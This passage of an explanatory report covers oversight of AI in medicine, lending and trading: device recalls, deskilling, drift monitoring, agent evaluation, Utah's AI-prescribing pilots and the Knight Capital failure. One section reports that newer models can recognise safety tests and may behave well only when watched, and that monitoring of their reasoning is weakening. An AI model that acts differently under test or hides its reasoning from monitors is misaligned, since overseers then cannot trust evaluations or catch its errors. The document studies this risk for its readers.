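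### What recalls reveal

Recall records cover many AI products besides sepsis models. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had cleared, of which 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. Some were recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recalls, and errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that reach the market by the same route.

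That route relies on substantial equivalence to an existing device and doesn't require a prospective test on patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, year and medical specialty.

A follow-up study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern but with much more uncertainty. Among 903 devices, 7.8% of those without a clinical study had recalls, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other features, the estimated risk of a recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Products that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone, so some of the recalls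 may have had little to do with AI.

Recalls also count only the faults that somebody noticed, so a manufacturer that never checks its devices could have no recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. Alternatively, these companies may have more customers, who find more faults.

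### Doctors who get used to AI

Doctors' own performance can also change once they have AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using such a system in some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the system's introduction with those from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A hospital that measured only the AI-assisted examinations would have missed this decline.

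*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study's weaknesses. The study wasn't a randomised comparison of the two periods, and it didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The patients also differed, though the later group included more men, who have more adenomas. This should have raised the detection rate, which makes the result more striking.

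A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, the less experienced group's final rate was about the same as its first.

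Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the AI, and people who don't rely on a tool have little reason to lose their skills. The Norwegian results also don't rule out a fall of about five percentage points.

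Even a temporary loss would matter to an organisation that expects its staff to take over as soon as the AI fails. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with and without AI. A hospital could turn the system off on a few random days each month, but it would need about 800 examinations in each period to detect a six-point fall reliably, so it could track its doctors as a group but probably not individually.

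### How monitoring works

The earliest warning usually comes from the inputs, since a bank knows who has applied for loans long before it knows who will repay. Lenders often measure drift in their applicants' scores with the population stability index. They divide the scores into bands, compare each band's current share of applicants with its share when they built the model, and add up the results:

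Index = sum over bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual ÷ expected)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. Suppose applicants were originally split 50/50 between the low and high bands and are now split 60/40.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Actual − expected | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.182 | 0.018 |
| High | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |

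The index is about 0.04. The two numbers in each product always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift. A 70/30 split would give 0.17 and a 75/25 split would give 0.27.

The rule of thumb doesn't account for sample size. With 50 applicants, a split at least as uneven as 60/40 would occur by chance about one time in five, but with 10,000 it would almost certainly reflect a real change. The index also doesn't measure accuracy. It rises if a bank advertises to younger people, even if the scorer rates them accurately, and it stays at zero if defaults double in both bands while the split remains 50/50.

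The bank therefore also has to compare predictions with outcomes and decide in advance which results it will act on. Suppose an agent normally errs in 0.5% of cases, and the bank checks 400 random cases a month carefully enough to find every error. The bank would expect to find two errors a month, or eight if the error rate rose to 2%.

| The bank acts on | False alarms at 0.5% | Chance of noticing 2% within a month |
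|---|---|---|
| 4 or more errors | 14% of months | 96% |
| 6 or more errors | 2% of months | 81% |

The bank could use both limits, so that four errors lead to a larger test and six put the agent back under prior approval. Changes such as a new product, a new type of customer or a new model version should also lead to a retest, even before any errors appear. SR 26-2's ongoing monitoring and the FDA's change control plans both depend on such choices but leave them largely to the bank or the manufacturer.

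Hospitals plot results over time on control charts, which mark the range of normal variation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* cautions that many of these methods come from manufacturing, where the data are much more uniform. A hospital can't keep its mix of patients the same from week to week, as a factory can with its raw materials.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender can find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose a scoring model predicts that 30% of refused applicants would default, and the lender gives 200 of them $1,000 each. If 40 default, the true rate among all refused applicants is probably between 15% and 26%, so the model overestimates their risk. The lender would lose at most $40,000 on those defaults. Checking whether refused applicants repaid other lenders is cheaper but less reliable,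 because those who found another lender were probably more likely to repay than the rest.

Successful treatment can also make a medical model look inaccurate. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to go into septic shock, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of those cases, so only 20 patients go into shock. The model then appears to have been wrong about the other 80, although it helped prevent shock in 40 of them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes such a model as a victim of its own success. According to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, the distortion grows as the model does more good.

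The opposite problem, a harmful model with a good record, is more dangerous. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that certain patients will die whatever doctors do, and doctors therefore withhold intensive treatment. More of these patients die, which makes the model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still keep a good AUC, and that a fall in the AUC after launch can be a sign that the model is helping.

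The paper suggests that cases of sepsis prevented after an alert could change how results like the one from Michigan are interpreted. Such cases might explain some of the apparent false alarms there, but not the 1,709 stays in which patients developed sepsis without an alert.

A hospital can avoid both distortions by withholding the model's output for randomly chosen patients and comparing its predictions with what happens to them. Withholding the output becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the model, because those patients may get worse care. It is easiest to defend at the start, when nobody knows whether the model helps.

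Some outcomes can be observed only after a long delay. The Swedish breast-screening trial enrolled its last women in December 2022, and its results on interval cancers came out in 2026. A hospital can use an earlier outcome as a warning. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well it predicts five-day survival. A lender could similarly look at missed payments in the first three months, but these could hold steady while later defaults rise, for instance if many loans have a low introductory interest rate.

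A vendor can also change a model without telling its customers. If a bank uses a model over the internet, last month's error rate may describe a version that no longer exists. A contract can require notice of changes, but the bank should also check for them itself. It could keep 500 old loan files, run them through the model every night and compare the decisions with earlier ones. Language models can give different answers to the same question even without an update, so the bank first has to measure how much the decisions normally vary.

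### What to measure in an agent

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm if the user notices the mistake, but an agent may act on a wrong answer before anyone notices. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that popular benchmarks mostly measure whether agents can complete tasks, and don't by themselves show whether agents resist manipulation or behave well over long tasks. An agent that paid the right invoice after opening payroll records it had no reason to see would get full marks on a test that checked only the payment.

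For an agent that pays invoices, a bank would need to measure at least the following.

| What to measure | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Actions | Pays the right amount to the wrong account |
| Tool use | Pays without opening the delivery note |
| Escalations | Pays an unclear invoice instead of passing it to a clerk |
| Access | Reads files that the task doesn't require |

A record of escalations should show both the share of cases needing a person that the agent escalated and the share of its escalations that were unnecessary. Suppose 10 of 100 invoices need a clerk, and the agent escalates 20, including 8 of those 10. It has caught 80% of the invoices that needed a clerk, but 60% of its escalations were unnecessary. The first figure is not enough on its own, because an agent that escalated every invoice would score 100% and save no work.

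An evaluation harness is software that runs an agent through set tasks and scores each step. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) describes one for agents that answer questions about British financial rules. It checks whether the agent cites real provisions, bases its answer on them, uses the required format and escalates when it should. It also counts unsafe actions and uses a language model to rate answers against 16 principles drawn from the Financial Conduct Authority's rules. A separate program with fixed rules can block an answer that cites nothing and send the case to a person. In a small trial with a weak agent, this program reduced unsafe actions from four to one across 12 tasks.

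Sarkar's most useful result is that small tests are unreliable. The same language model ran the same eight tasks twice, with nominally identical settings. It escalated every case that needed a person in one run and only half in the other. About a quarter of the tasks needed escalation, so the difference was probably a single task. Extra training seemed to make the agent worse at escalating in one run and better in the other.

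To estimate an escalation rate of about 80% to within 10 points, a bank would need around 60 cases that require a person, or 240 tasks in total at the same proportion. Experts would also have to decide which cases require a person. Sarkar generated the labels from templates, without a compliance professional, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent escalates the cases a bank would want escalated.

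### Models that recognise tests

Test results help a bank only if the agent behaves the same way in actual use. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

If a model can recognise tests, it may pass them because it behaves well generally or because it behaves well only when it suspects a test. Recognising a test doesn't prove that the model behaves better because of it, but more tests of the same kind can't show which explanation is correct.

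Tests based on real work are harder for an agent to recognise as tests. A bank could give its agent real invoices and record the payments it tries to make without sending them. The software would have to return realistic confirmations, because their absence could reveal the test. The bank could also compare test results with a carefully checked sample of live decisions. If the agent errs in 0.2% of test cases and 1% of live ones, the bank shouldn't rely on the test, whether the agent recognised it or the live cases were harder.

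Unreliable tests make it more important to monitor systems during use, but monitoring may be getting harder too. A common method is to have a second language model read the agent's actions and written reasoning, and look for mistakes, unauthorised actions or strategies that nobody approved. The AI Security Institute, the British government's research body for AI safety, tests advanced models before their release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this method possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind that report, found that some of them were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

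A bank can match every payment against an order and a delivery note. This gives it some protection that a general-purpose monitor lacks, however little the agent's reasoning reveals. Legal advice and treatment plans have no equivalent record to match against, so a law firm or hospital would depend more on monitoring the agent itself.

### Whether monitoring increases adoption

In theory, monitoring makes organisations more willing to use an agent, because it limits how much a bad one can cost. In the earlier invoice example, an agent with a 5% error rate lost $80 per case, or $8 million over 100,000 invoices. If monitoring stopped it after 1,000 invoices, the loss would be about $80,000. An organisation that couldn't risk the larger loss might accept the smaller one, even if it trusted the agent no more than before.

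The history of the sepsis model doesn't fit this very well. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version without adequate evidence that it worked. The Michigan study then found that it performed badly, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it four years later, in August 2025, according to figures that Epic gave Wong, Currey and colleagues. However, the model only alerts staff, and hospitals might demand more evidence before they let a system start treatment by itself.

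Evaluation can also reduce adoption, sometimes for good reason. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford tried an AI system for three months and found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the unit stopped using the system.

Outside evaluation probably helped the second version of the sepsis model spread, since that version addressed problems researchers had found in the first. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. But the second version was also more accurate, so its spread doesn't show that monitoring increases adoption when accuracy stays the same.

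The Swedish screening trial comes closer to showing that safeguards are a condition for adoption, because its organisers built in a safety check before they let one radiologist read most of the images. But nobody tested whether the clinics would have refused to take part without that check.

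## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

In January 2026 Utah launched a trial of an AI system that could eventually renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctronic, which built the system, runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The trial combines disclosure to patients, human review and regular measurement, and the state planned to reduce the human review in steps.

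Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that seven months after launch, the trial was still in its first phase, with doctors approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The trial is therefore better evidence of what a state requires before granting autonomy than of how the system performs alone.

### What Utah agreed to

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can give a company temporary relief from state rules only if the agency that regulates the field also signs. The office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite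 its title.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or its label. The system checks a prescription network for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

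The system is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician. The agreement's drug list has 192 entries, although Fierce Healthcare reports 191. The drugs range from vitamin E to antidepressants and blood thinners, so a wrong renewal could be harmless or very dangerous.

The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly and doctors review all of them afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

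*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, calls the safeguards meaningful. The main weakness is that the agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but not the results it needs to move to the next. For instance, Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with the system, but there is no minimum rate. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it hasn't committed to acting if results fall below a set level, and continuous evaluation requires that commitment.

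The disclosure terms are stronger. Before a renewal starts, patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with AI, how Doctronic will use their data and where they can complain. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system. Doctronic logs each decision and sends the state a monthly report with the numbers of approvals and refusals, agreement rates, complaints, any known harm and a random sample of cases. The state has published the agreement and summaries of the results.

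The liability arrangements are harder to follow. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, and the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, so a named doctor could face a malpractice claim over a renewal they never saw, though they probably wouldn't lose their licence.

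This gives doctors some protection from becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. It also gives them less reason to worry about what the system sends out in their name. The state requires companies to self-insure or buy malpractice cover that explicitly includes AI. Such cover could become harder to find if more insurers exclude AI.

### Results from the first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Doctronic's own physicians had reviewed the cases. The table shows what happened to a typical 100 requests, based on percentages reported by Fierce Healthcare and the assumption that the escalation figures apply to every case the system didn't recommend for renewal.

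| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| System recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| System recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| System escalated the request, and physicians agreed | 19 |
| System escalated the request, and physicians called this overly cautious | 9 |

The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Agreement rises to 97% if approval by either of two physicians counts. But a second physician reviewed a case only when the first had asked for more information instead of approving the renewal, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

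Suppose the system recommends 100 renewals. The first physician approves 91, and the second approves six of the other nine, which gives the 97%. If the second physician had also checked the 91 and questioned six, both physicians would have agreed with the system in only 85 cases. The 91% is the fairer figure because every recommendation is judged the same way.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, and the precision of these figures depends heavily on it. If the system had recommended 180 renewals, a 91% agreement rate would be compatible with a true rate of about 86% to 94%. With 50 renewals, the range would be about 80% to 96%.

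The state told its medical board in a slide deck, *Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. The second reviews can't establish this, because they covered only cases that had already raised doubt. To measure how often physicians agree with each other, the state would need two of them to judge the same randomly chosen cases independently.

The disagreements so far seem to have been mild. In an update from about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated each disagreement on a published risk scale, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.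 The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found 31% of its escalations overly cautious. That might help patients, because a delayed renewal can interrupt treatment. But the first five months' results would then be less informative about the tuned system, which may approve more of the cases it should escalate. The agreement allows regular updates but doesn't require Doctronic to repeat a phase after a major one.

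### Agreement thresholds

Later agreements have numerical thresholds. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as common antidepressants. It can't renew benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or controlled substances, and it passes the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, the thresholds are more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

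In October 2026 the state went further and authorised Nolla Health's app to write first prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their face from five angles, and the app chooses a treatment in 10 to 15 minutes. Lund (2026) reports in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* that Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval to move to the next stage.

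| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Prescribe acne creams and gels |
| Doctors approve beforehand | 250 patients (since changed) | 250 requests | 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Later review | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | 10% a month, plus escalations and side effects |
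| Agreement needed | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests. Four disagreements is a rate of 1.6%, but chance plays a large part in a sample this small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 4%. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the system and the doctors always agree. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of seeing none in 250 cases is:

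(1 − p)^250

The chance of a perfect score in 250 cases falls to 5% when the disagreement rate, p, is about 1.2%, so a perfect score can't rule out rates up to that limit. For 1,000 cases the limit is about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of the limit.

The next table shows how likely Legion would be to pass each test at different true rates of disagreement. The second test allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests.

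| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first test | Chance of passing the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost zero |

The second test is much more likely to stop a poor system, but by then the system is already sending prescriptions to pharmacies without prior approval. A system with a 2% disagreement rate would have a 44% chance of reaching this stage. This risk may be acceptable for a drug the patient already takes, because a doctor who spots a mistake a few days later can usually still correct it.

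Nolla's threshold is less demanding. Five disagreements among its first 100 patients would be compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 1.6% to 11%. New prescriptions are generally riskier than renewals and would normally need a higher threshold, but Nolla can prescribe only creams and gels, and a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrongly renewed antidepressant. Nolla also has to exclude minors, severe cases and patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

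Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both Nolla's and Legion's tests, while its 97% rate would pass Nolla's but fail Legion's. The state's definition of agreement therefore matters about as much as its threshold.

A very high threshold can also backfire. If two careful physicians would agree in only 91% of cases, even a flawless system couldn't reliably get more than 98% agreement from physicians unless they deferred to it instead of judging independently. Physicians may agree more often about Legion's short list of drugs than about Doctronic's long one, but the state should measure how often they agree before it sets a threshold.

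Under Doctronic's original terms, problems with rare drugs could also go unnoticed among the results for common ones. A sample of 250 patients might include many with high blood pressure and only a few on blood thinners. The state has since changed the rule. Each group of medications now moves to the second phase only after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, Doctronic needs 2,250 prescriptions before the last group can move on. The new rule is an improvement, though it makes the first phase much longer.

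### Why agreement isn't the same as safety

The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the system had collected. Suppose a patient on blood-pressure medicine has fainted twice in the past month, but the system never asks about fainting and the patient doesn't mention it. The system recommends renewal, the physician sees nothing wrong, and the case counts as agreement. A physician with the patient's full medical record might have found the problem.

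The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this weakness in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It discussed whether Doctronic should need access to the patient's record from their usual doctor, and how much information doctors normally have when they renew a prescription. Comparing Doctronic with doctors is fair, because a rushed doctor may not look at the whole record either. The state later told the medical board that it was improving the requirements for health records.

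Physicians may also agree because they aren't checking carefully. Automation bias affected trained doctors in the experiments described earlier, and these physicians work for a company that benefits when they agree with its system. The published terms don't require Doctronic to test its reviewers with planted errors.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether the physician wants a more recent blood test or notices a dangerous combination of drugs. Doctronic's risk ratings help with this, but only for errors that a reviewer noticed.

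Rare harms are the hardest to detect. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance that the first 250 renewals included no such case. Monthly sampling wouldn't help much. If two of a month's 2,000 renewals were dangerous, a random 10% sample would miss both 81% of the time. The state would have to rely on patients, pharmacists and hospitals to notice the harm and connect it with the renewal, and Doctronic only has to report the harm it becomes aware of.

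A better test would follow what happens to patients. Utah could randomly offer the service to some eligible patients and not to others, then compare hospital admissions, side effects and missed doses. Comparing missed doses would also test the service's intended benefit, which is that people take their medicine more regularly. Detecting serious harms would require a very large trial, but a trial of a few thousand patients could show whether people went without their medicine less often.

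Doctronic's application gave the state little direct evidence about renewals. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another 90 days. Doctronic's two founders also co-wrote the study.

### The dispute with the medical board

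In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme to be suspended immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions, and check whether the treatment still works. Otherwise a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

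The board was right to complain about the timing. Doctronic's proposal had presented the trial as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share the results with the board, so there was little reason to leave it out before the launch. The board's clinical argument supports careful renewals better than it supports renewals by humans, because doctors sometimes renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, as Doctronic pointed out in its proposal.

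The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that physicians still reviewed every renewal, so the programme was already operating safely. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The reply also points out that the board had only an advisory role and should have agreed on such a letter in a public meeting.

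The argument about physician review addressed the demand for immediate suspension but not the board's broader concern, because the trial was meant to remove that review. A better answer would have been to commit to a threshold for the second phase. The state instead invited the board to look at the data, comment on future proposals and help find specialists to assess them.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, wrote to the board in June. It argued that agreement rates alone don't show the system is safe to use independently, warned that reviewers could trust it too much, and said responsibility for harm was unclear. Before the state removed prior review, the college wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence from varied groups of patients, including evidence on whether the system misses important problems or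 treats some groups worse.

This is a demanding standard that doctors' own renewals have presumably never had to meet, but a fault in Doctronic's system could affect far more patients than one doctor's bad habits. The college also left room for autonomy if the evidence was good enough, so its position is closer to the state's than the public dispute suggests.

The state then started an independent review of Doctronic's data, set up a joint working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative that can be habit-forming, and flecainide, a heart drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the working group would help the office do more and better work. The state also asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

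The working group appears to be a direct response to the board's letter, but the other changes may not be, because the state had said it would adjust the trial as evidence came in.

### The October 2026 pilots

On 5 October the state announced three more healthcare pilots, including Nolla's. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. August AI runs the refill pilot. Expect Fitness will assess patients who need pelvic floor therapy, screen their symptoms and give them exercises. All three pilots could eventually work without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

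*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state brought in outside evaluators at the same time. The office says that auditing firms and academic health organisations review anonymised records of the systems' decisions and test their safeguards. New proposals will also need a clinical and technical assessment by evaluators the office has approved. These checks address much of the criticism that Doctronic's own staff had graded its system, though the evaluators can only judge what the records contain.

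The rules for responding to failures have also become clearer. After a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, a company must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. The general power to cancel Doctronic's agreement was not tied to specific events like these.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health, two of the state's main health systems, have signed on. They could make the trials much more informative by sharing what they know, because a hospital may see a patient's bad reaction long before the company hears of it.

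The state is also considering permanent rules. Under one model in its slides to the board, which resembles the licensing proposals for AI doctors, a system would pass an FDA evaluation, complete a "digital residency" under state monitoring and then remain subject to discipline.

### Whose trust mattered

Patients had to be willing to use the service, and some evidently were. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", though he gave no figures. But a doctor approved every renewal, so these patients' behaviour doesn't show whether they would trust the system alone. Their willingness also could not have made it legal for the system to renew prescriptions without a doctor.

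Doctors outside the company had even less formal power. Neither the board that licenses Utah's physicians nor the largest group of American internists could stop the trial. The state could launch it without their trust, though their objections probably influenced the conditions.

The state's willingness to allow the trials mattered most. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* confirms that outside clinicians only advise and that the AI office decides whether a pilot goes ahead, though the licensing division must also sign. If Utah is typical, a company that wants its system to act autonomously must first persuade a regulator, and surveys of patients or doctors may be a poor guide to when regulators will agree.

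However, the state didn't have to trust Doctronic's system very much, because doctors approved every renewal and the office could cancel the agreement whenever it liked. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these controls replaced some of the need for trust. The state gave physician review as its reason for refusing to suspend the trial, even though nobody had measured how many errors the reviewers caught. This is unusually direct evidence that human oversight can sustain adoption.

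The decision to let a group of drugs enter the second phase would be better evidence of whether evaluation leads to autonomy. Doctronic's 12 months ended in October 2026, and the office doesn't appear to have announced an extension. If it extends the agreement and removes prior review only for the groups where outside evaluators confirm good results, that would support the adoption claim. If it instead bases that decision on agreement rates from Doctronic's own physicians, the evaluation will have made autonomy easier to approve without showing that it is safe.

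## Failures and safeguards in trading and legal practice

Utah required a doctor to approve every renewal while it collected evidence. Stock markets long ago gave up having a person approve each order, because a trading system can send thousands in the time a person takes to read one. Brokers instead set limits beforehand, supervise the system while it runs and review its activity afterwards. Without these safeguards, a broker can collapse, as an American one did in 2012.

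### The Knight Capital failure

Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it made millions of unwanted trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million on them. It was using ordinary trading software with no language model. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

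Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. A router function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was full.

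In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at retail investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, but one of them missed the last of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

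Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. The limit didn't block new orders. Because the account mixed positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. The router stayed connected to the market while the technology team looked for the fault. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

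The SEC's order identifies several controls that Knight lacked.

| Missing control | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| A retest of Power Peg after the 2005 change | Shown that it no longer stopped |
| A second technician to check the installation | Found the eighth server |
| Error emails that someone had to read | Given nearly 90 minutes' warning |
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | Exposed 212 orders turning into millions |
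| A firm-wide capital limit that blocked orders | Stopped the trading automatically |
| Written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Spared staff from hunting for the fault in a live market |

Knight had human oversight in the sense that people watched the failure as it happened. But their main risk screen didn't show the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop an order. They could do little except guess, and one of their guesses made the failure worse.

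Knight also had regular reviews. The first mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, so it was poorly suited to finding missing ones. In October 2011, leftover test data got into live trading and cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. Five months later, its chief executive signed the required annual certificate without noticing that it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rules.

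### What the trading rules require

Knight broke a rule that was already in force, the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*. It requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, says in its *Market Access Rule* guidance that periodic tests of the controls are the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

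The European Union's standards go into more detail. The table compares the American rule with the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

| Stage | American rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Names no test | Tests away from live markets; a designated person authorises the launch; initial limits on orders and positions |
| Before each order | Capital, price, size and duplicate checks | Price, value and volume limits; a cap on repeated executions |
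| While trading | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | The trader and an independent risk function monitor live; alerts arrive within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Names no kill function | The firm can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders |
| Every year | Review and chief executive's certificate | Validation report; stress tests at twice the busiest volume of the past six months |

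The EU's cap on repeated executions suits a case like Knight's better than the kill function, which cancels only orders that haven't yet traded. Knight's orders traded within moments. Under the cap, the system switches off after a set number of repeats, even if no one has noticed the problem, and stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

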